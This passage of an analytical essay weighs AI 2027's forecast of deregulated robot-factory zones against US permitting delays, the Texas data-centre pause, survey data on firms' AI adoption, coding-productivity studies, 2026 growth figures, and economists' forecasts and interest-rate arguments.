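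Zones have failed because governments put them in poor regions for political reasons, or were late to deliver the roads and electricity they had promised. India passed a law in 2005 to encourage zones, but its state auditor reported in 2014 that only 152 of the 392 formally established zones were operating. The economist Jin Wang found that even in China, where zones raised foreign investment and wages, the later ones brought smaller benefits than the first.

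None of these zones had a superintelligent planner or trillions of dollars, so the averages are weak evidence of how fast AI 2027's zones would grow. But they are evidence against the idea that regulation is the main thing holding factories back. If it were, exempting firms from rules would have worked in more places.

### What slows a factory in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it, fund it or provide land for it. The most detailed study, an environmental impact statement, took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, and half were finished within three and a half years, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. In 2023, Congress set a general limit of two years. Few projects need an impact statement, and a company that refits its own factory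 with its own money often needs no federal environmental study. But a zone on federal land would need a study unless Congress or an agency exempted it.

States usually issue the permits for air pollution, even though the standards are federal. Cities and counties control zoning, building permits and fire inspections. Connecting to the grid involves utilities, grid operators and state regulators. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power stations completed in 2023 typically took about five years to go from connection request to operation. Factories that use electricity but don't supply it to the grid follow a different process, but a large one may still have to wait for new lines.

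Lawsuits can add years of uncertainty. The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for faster permits, looked at environmental-review cases that reached the appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. On average, the cases ended 4.2 years after the disputed approval, and the government won about four in five. Builders can often continue work during a case unless a judge orders them to stop, but lenders may not want to take the risk.

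| Delay | Typical length | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental study | Up to a year for a short study, several years for a full one | Agencies can shorten it, Congress can waive it |
| Air permit for a large new polluter | About a year | Mostly Congress, though states can decide faster |
| Zoning and building permits | Weeks to more than a year | Cities and states, or Congress on federal land |
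| Grid connection | Months to five years or more | Grid operators and regulators, but only the paperwork |
| Lawsuits | Often several years | Congress can limit them, except for constitutional claims |

A superintelligence could shorten some of these delays without anyone waiving a rule. It could write an environmental study in an afternoon and answer every objection the same day. Similarly, in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, AI bureaucrats help speed up reviews at the Food and Drug Administration. But residents would still need time to read the study, and judges would need time to hear their complaints.

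### What a president could do alone

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 and has to keep renewing, lets a president require companies to fill government orders before others. This could move the zones to the front of the queue for transformers or gearboxes, but the act doesn't suspend environmental or labour law. In AI 2027, the White House considers using the act to take data centres from OpenBrain's rivals. That would be legally doubtful, because the act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, when Congress didn't renew it. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

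Presidents can speed up the agencies they control. After President Trump declared an energy emergency in 2025, the Interior Department said it would finish full environmental studies of some energy projects in about 28 days. Some pollution laws also let a president exempt particular plants for national security reasons, but only under narrow conditions.

Congress could go much further. In 2005 it allowed the Secretary of Homeland Security to waive any law that would delay the construction of barriers on the Mexican border, and it restricted lawsuits against the waivers to constitutional claims. A law for AI 2027's zones could copy this almost word for word. But the border waivers didn't remove the need to buy private land, and disputes with landowners in Texas slowed construction there.

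Such a law would be the best legal route for the zones, and a frightened Congress could pass one in days. If it did so in February 2028, a lack of legal authority would not keep the zones from opening by May.

### Freedom cities

The closest real proposal is for "freedom cities", which Trump promoted in his 2023 campaign. In *Freedom Cities*, Lutter (2025) describes them as new urban districts on federal land, or on private land whose owners opt in, with fast permits and lighter environmental review. Lutter runs the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes the idea.

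According to Bloomberg Government's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* (2025), supporters of a draft bill wanted cities free from state law and most federal rules, including the Clean Water Act, workplace safety law and the tax code. Tom W. Bell, a law professor who was helping to develop the legal case, argued that the Constitution lets Congress set all the rules on land the government owns. Andrew Mergen, who teaches environmental law at Harvard, agreed that Congress had the authority, but said Congress had never used it on this scale.

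Some advocates hoped to avoid Congress. *Plans for Deregulated “Freedom Cities” Moving Forward*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, lists executive orders and agreements between states as alternatives. Neither looks strong enough for the scenario in AI 2027, because a president can't cancel an act of Congress by order and states can't suspend federal law by agreeing with each other.

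No freedom-cities law appears to have passed by December 2026. The similarly named Freedom to Build Act, a Senate bill from March 2026, is about housing. Its stated purpose is to create a federal designation for certain localities (U.S. Congress, 2026), and a builders' group praises its incentives for places that voluntarily ease their rules (Senator Hagerty's office, *Hagerty Introduces Freedom to Build Act to Make Housing Affordable Again*, 2026). Congress can evidently agree on small exemptions, since in July 2026 it shortened environmental review for some federally funded housing (National Law Review, *A Mixed Verdict on the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*).

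Large land transfers look harder. In 2025, Western lawmakers tried to sell large areas of public land, including more than two million acres in one proposal, but they met opposition from both parties and failed. In November 2026, the Interior Department published a new plan to sell land to states, tribes and local governments. The Associated Press's *Trump administration wants to sell public lands and shrink the federal estate* (2026) reports that a Republican former Interior secretary immediately opposed the plan, and that Democrats, who take the majority in January, promised to fight any sales.

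The factories in AI 2027 may not need much land, however. Making 12 million humanoids a year would take roughly 130 million square feet of factory floor, which could fit on about 3,000 acres. A freedom city would cover 50,000 acres on average, according to a policy memo from one group behind the idea. The zones would need more space for suppliers, roads and power, but a few military bases might be enough to start with. Phil Chang, a commissioner in an Oregon county that freedom city supporters had picked out, said new housing there was held back by a lack of pipes, roads, materials and workers, not land. A factory would face much the same shortages.

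### Two kinds of emergency speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is the best recent example of a government acting quickly. It began in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December, although vaccines had usually taken around ten years to develop. The government still required large clinical trials, but it paid companies to build production lines before the trials had finished, so that steps that normally happen in sequence could happen at the same time.

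Production of Covid-19 vaccines was slower than approval. Operation Warp Speed first aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had released only about 64 million by the end of that month, according to the Government Accountability Office. Factories were short of materials, equipment and trained staff. This is mixed evidence for AI 2027, because a determined government can remove years of waiting, but physical production then becomes the limit within months.

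xAI avoided part of the wait for grid power at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, by running gas turbines beside it. It ran many of them without air permits, arguing that temporary machines didn't need them. The county approved 15 of the turbines in July 2025, about a year after the site began operating, despite residents' objections over pollution.

The federal government has also offered its own land. According to TechRadar's *'Public lands belong in public hands'*, the Energy Department has made sites available in states including Kentucky and Ohio, and companies are developing data centres on Army property in Texas and Utah. The New Republic's *Trump Expands His Plan to Have Data Centers Take Over Public Lands* reports that officials were considering 12 more on 17,600 acres in six western states. It also says that more than 500 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres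 during 2026. A bill in the House would stop developers from building them on much federal land without Congress's approval.

### The Texas pause

Resistance to data centres had seemed unlikely in Texas, which had attracted them with quick permits and light regulation. By August 2026, companies had requested 474 gigawatts of new power from the state's grid, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). That is more than five times the most electricity the state had ever used at once.

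On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a grid connection and stopped approvals until it was complete. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reported that the grid operator, ERCOT, suspended notices it had planned to send to the first group of large projects four days later. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to pause permits as well. Some construction permits went through anyway, and the agency eventually shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

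Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter pause. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the environmental agency resumed its reviews later that month and that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre. The grid audit was due on 10 December, and regulators planned to discuss it a week later. Hinojosa still intended to impose a moratorium when she took office in January, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

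A little over four months passed between the cancelled notices and the regulators' meeting, about as long as AI 2027's slowdown ending allows for robot production to rise to a million a month. The audit itself added less delay than that. According to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*, an ERCOT official told the state's utility regulators that the operator had already planned similar checks over the following months. The checks were needed because many of the requests were probably speculative. Developers had to prove they controlled a site, show orders for equipment and commit $50,000 per megawatt. If Texas had waived these rules, real projects would have had to wait behind speculative ones.

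A robot factory might be more popular than a data centre, because it would employ far more people at first. But AI 2027 expects the public to be hostile. In its slowdown ending, most voters want AI progress to stop, and the zones open during a presidential election campaign. The scenario relies on rivalry with China to outweigh this hostility. Alexander adds that a superintelligence would be very good at politics and would generally get what it wanted. Texas shows how quickly a friendly government can change its mind, though nobody there believed a rival was months from winning an arms race.

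### Rules worth keeping

Some rules only cause delay, such as one requiring a second hearing on a question that officials have already settled. Others prevent fires, injuries or bad products, and even a planner who cared only about output would want to keep them. American safety law requires workers to cut the power to a machine and lock the switch before they repair it. This takes minutes, but without it, new workers installing presses under an AI's instructions could lose their hands, and the line would stop for much longer.

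Haste caused this kind of loss during the vaccine programme. In early 2021, the contractor Emergent BioSolutions was making two companies' vaccines in Baltimore when it contaminated one with an ingredient of the other, ruining up to 15 million doses. Inspectors found poor cleaning and training, and production stopped for more than three months.

A fire at the Aricell battery factory in South Korea killed 23 people in June 2024. Police said the company had rushed to meet a military order after failing a quality test, and had put untrained temporary workers on the production line. AI 2027's zones would also make battery-powered machines for an army, with new workers and a tight deadline. A superintelligence watching every worker might prevent such accidents better than any inspector. It would do so by enforcing safety rules, perhaps stricter than today's.

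### How much time zones could save

China's building times give a rough idea of how much time a factory project could save if the United States waived every rule that causes legal delays. The estimates below use the construction and refit times given earlier, and the time saved on a refit is a guess.

| Project | Ordinary American time | With every delaying rule waived | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
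| Refit of a car plant | 6–10 months | 5–9 months | about 1.1–1.2 times |
| New factory on private land | about 2 years | 6–12 months | 2–4 times |
| New factory after a full federal study | about 5½ years | 6–12 months | 5–11 times |
| Connection that needs a new large transformer | 2–4 years | nearly the same, unless the zone jumps the queue | little |

The third row adds two years of construction to the three and a half years that the middle environmental study took. The second and third rows probably overstate the zones' benefits, because Chinese builders also have more experience, closer suppliers and larger crews, which no waiver would provide.

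Waivers would therefore help least with the conversions that must happen first in AI 2027. A factory being refitted already has a building, a grid connection, a workforce and most of its permits, so nearly all the time goes on tools and installation. Legal changes alone could save perhaps a month, a small part of the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and colleagues assume. Once the converted plants were producing robots, the zones could save a year or more on each new factory, which matters a great deal to an economy that is supposed to double every year.

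The savings would also be larger in America than in China, so waiving the rules would mostly help the United States to catch up.

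## What adoption, output and forecasts show so far

No government has opened a zone like those in AI 2027, and nobody has built the scenario's superintelligence, so the pace of industrial change it describes remains untested. The available figures show how fast ordinary firms are adopting current AI. They can't refute AI 2027, because the scenario places its industrial change after superintelligence. Both Kokotajlo and his critics would predict slow adoption before 2028. The figures are more useful for checking narrower claims, such as whether more AI work leads to more output and whether investors would fund a build-up.

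### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The results below come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

| Two weeks ending | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 8 February 2026 | 17.5% |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
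| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026, reworded question | 25.0% |

The share of American businesses using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in under eleven months. At that rate, half would be using it by late 2029. That is quick compared with the decades factories took to make good use of electricity, but it isn't sudden.

Firms have also predicted their own adoption fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and adoption matched their plans by the end of June. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the Census figure had reached 21.7% by late June. This favours the diffusion researchers, who expect firms to adopt AI at a pace they can plan for.

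A count of firms gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed about 32% of workers, but 57% of those firms used it in three or fewer parts of the business. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to about 40% in October.

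Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and only about 12% of those large firms said yes in September 2025. It then began asking about use in any business function, which includes drafting emails. The old question was more relevant to factories. The survey has used the term "Super Intelligence" since October 2026 because of an executive order, but it still means ordinary AI.

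Firms' gains from AI are better evidence for the slow view than their adoption rates. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

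Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

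### More code than software

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, so their work should show early whether doing one task much faster leads to more finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They recorded when each developer began using an AI tool and compared that developer's activity with that of a similarly active developer one year earlier. They chose comparison developers from the previous year because many people who seemed not to be using AI may have been using it privately.

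AI coding tools came in three generations. The first suggested code as the developer typed, the second worked alongside the developer, and the third could work on an assigned task alone. Together they raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, but their effect on finished software was much smaller.

| Measure | After adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
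| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and launch the product. They infer an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. If writing code were half the cost of software, an elasticity of 0.25 would mean that unlimited code raises output by only about 26%.

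This is some of the best evidence so far that weak links exist in practice. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features soon returned to their old pace, so enthusiasm for new tools explains little of the rise in activity. But the release figure may be a little low, because it leaves out any help from the agents that worked alone, which couldn't publish a release.

Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps on four marketplaces had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover the software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could lie.

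*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one company that sells software to other businesses. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for the tools without limiting their use, so the researchers treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

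Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and two other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

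The work piled up at review, where each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests. The company then gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, though this is only a rough test of quality.

Kokotajlo could fairly cite this as a bottleneck that machines cleared within months once they could do the work. A factory could speed up its paperwork in the same way, but it would still have to run a gearbox for months to see whether it lasts.

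AI also helped far less with old code. Adopting it raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result resembles what happened with electric motors, and it may apply to AI 2027 because the scenario's first robots come from old factories.

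The two studies differ on why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose sharply when a better model came out, so they credit the models more than practice. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gains rose with each developer's accumulated use. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because the gains jumped as much at a made-up release date as at the real ones. A superintelligence might bring large gains almost at once if better models explain the growth, but if practice explains it, people would hold the superintelligence back for as long as it needed their help.

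### Growth in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The government had first estimated 3.4%, and second-quarter growth was 2.2%. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, also rose quickly in the third quarter. The table combines figures from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

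| Period | Annual productivity growth |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annual rate | 3.6% |
| Manufacturing, same quarter, annual rate | 0.3% |

Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend in productivity, which rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 but only 2.3% over the whole year. Over longer periods, productivity has grown faster than it did in the 2010s, but its growth hasn't closely followed AI use. It grew faster in 2024 than in 2025, when more firms were using AI. The manufacturing figure, which is the most relevant to AI 2027's factories, shows almost no growth.

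Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the improvement in productivity. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* reports that Goldman Sachs found the gains concentrated in technology and related sectors such as engineering and consulting, but thought it "probably premature" to credit AI with all of them. *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, suggested that spending on AI had probably fuelled the jump in 2025. It also noted that trade and immigration policies had held back hiring, which can temporarily raise output per hour without new technology.

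Spending on AI also affects GDP differently from using it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI it runs is never useful. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. He also quotes Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas, who said the AI build-out was supporting the economy but was "not the only thing driving economic growth". This is much better evidence that companies will invest heavily in AI than that AI has raised the country's productivity.

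Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. This is consistent with a rising capital share, which Nordhaus looked for as a sign of an approaching singularity, but a weak job market could also cause the fall.

### From data centres to robot factories

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. OpenAI was earning over $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, according to Sherwood News, and close to $70 billion by September 2026, if Axios's unnamed sources are right. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion.

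Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. At that rate, spending doubles about every 15 months. The total is about six times what AI 2027's 12 million robots a year would cost at Todd's price of $10,000 each. Scott Alexander's claim that money would be the easy part looks strong, especially because these companies have raised their spending this fast without a war or a superintelligence.

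The speed of data centre construction is only partial evidence of how quickly robot factories could be built, because data centres such as Colossus receive their chips already made. If a zone ordered ten million capable robots, no supplier would be ready to provide them.

Rainey reports that imports of chips and other AI goods surged, so American companies could build quickly partly because factories abroad had expanded to supply them. AI 2027's American zones, by contrast, would need gearboxes and magnets whose main suppliers include China, the rival they were arming against.

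Data centre spending may already be taking builders away from other work. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, and Rainey says data centres displaced home building. An Associated Press report, Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), attributes the fall to high mortgage rates instead, though both may have contributed. If data centres did contribute, zones that spent trillions would presumably leave far fewer builders for other work.

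The boom could also stop before any superintelligence arrives. HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026) reports that economists think equipment investment may slow as investors look harder at what AI companies are worth. In *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics instead predicts that growth will rely more and more on investment in AI and defence.

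### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). It asked them to suppose that AI improved very fast and was better than people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this "rapid" scenario a 14% chance of being the closest to what happens.

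The table converts the median forecasts into doubling times. The figures for the rapid scenario come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

| Forecast | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Typical official or private long-run forecast | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Median in the survey, with no scenario assumed | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Economists, rapid AI progress, 2050 | 3.5% | 20 years |
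| AI experts, rapid AI progress, 2050 | 5.3% | 13 years |
| AI 2027's zones, if self-sufficient | 100% | 1 year |

Morningstar compares the economists' forecast with the boom after the Second World War, when American growth averaged about 4%. The extra growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than it would be at 2.5% a year. But neither the median economist nor the median AI expert expects explosive growth, even when told to assume AI that beats people at many physical tasks.

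This survey result is stronger evidence of what economists believe about AI 2027's premise than any adoption figure, because it removes most of the disagreement about when capable AI will arrive. Respondents disagreed mainly about such AI's economic effects, and less about how capable AI would become. But the survey's rapid scenario doesn't include superintelligence or governments that hand factories to an AI, and the medians don't show the views of the few who expect much faster growth. Economists also have no experience of an economy that can manufacture workers, so their agreement may partly reflect the long record of growth near 2%.

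### What interest rates might reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations may be worth more than answers to a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates would show whether markets expect AI to transform the economy. Someone who expects to be ten times as rich in a few years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If many people think this way, lenders can charge more. The textbook formula is:

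r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, g is how fast people expect their spending to grow, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Even a one-in-ten chance of 30% growth in the coming year would raise the one-year rate to between 5% and 6%.

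Fear of extinction should also raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future that may not come. Yet when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect of growth on borrowing depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the same goods, people will want to spend sooner. But if it brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for ageing, people may want to save for them, and rates might not rise.

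People might also save because they fear being left behind. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households whose share of future AI workers depends on how much wealth they own when transformative AI arrives, which gives them a strong reason to save beforehand. Even so, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% when households don't compete for AI workers. This result supports the prediction that rates would rise well before the technology existed.

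The argument about extinction seems weaker. Few people who feared extinction would borrow heavily to spend now, because they would have to repay the loan if they were wrong. A low interest rate can also reflect a mix of beliefs, with some chance of a boom and some of stagnation.

The zones in AI 2027 reinvest most of what they make, so ordinary people's spending might barely grow in 2028 even if the number of robots grew very rapidly. An investor who fully believed the scenario might therefore see less reason to spend early than the formula implies. But that investor would also expect companies to borrow trillions of dollars to build the zones, which should push interest rates up anyway.

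A low interest rate would be good evidence that investors don't expect this, provided they have thought about it. A high rate would be harder to interpret, because it could have causes other than an approaching superintelligence. American prices were 3.8% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, and Brown thinks strong growth could give the Federal Reserve more room to raise rates.

### What AI 2027 predicted for 2025 and 2026

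AI 2027 predicted little change in the wider economy by this point, and no industrial boom in 2025 or 2026. In its account of 2025, AI agents are unreliable and expensive, but many companies still find uses for them. By late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others, junior programmers are struggling to find work, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year.

The prediction about agents has held up well, since more large firms are scaling them up without reporting more profit. The evidence on jobs roughly fits too. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Among owners using AI, 6% had cut staff because of it, 5% had added staff, and about 84% reported no change. These businesses aren't typical of the country, and the survey doesn't single out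 junior programmers. HeadTopics reports that an AI-led stock market sell-off had begun by late November.

AI 2027 also has AI speeding up its leading company's algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026. An estimate by He and colleagues of 46% more pull requests by April is close in size, but it measures activity at a software company, not algorithmic progress. Demirer and colleagues found that most of such a gain can disappear before it reaches a finished product.

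The scenario's revenue forecast may prove too low. If the September report is right, OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in nine months, and would have to grow by about 70% in the next nine to match the scenario's $120 billion a year by mid-2027.
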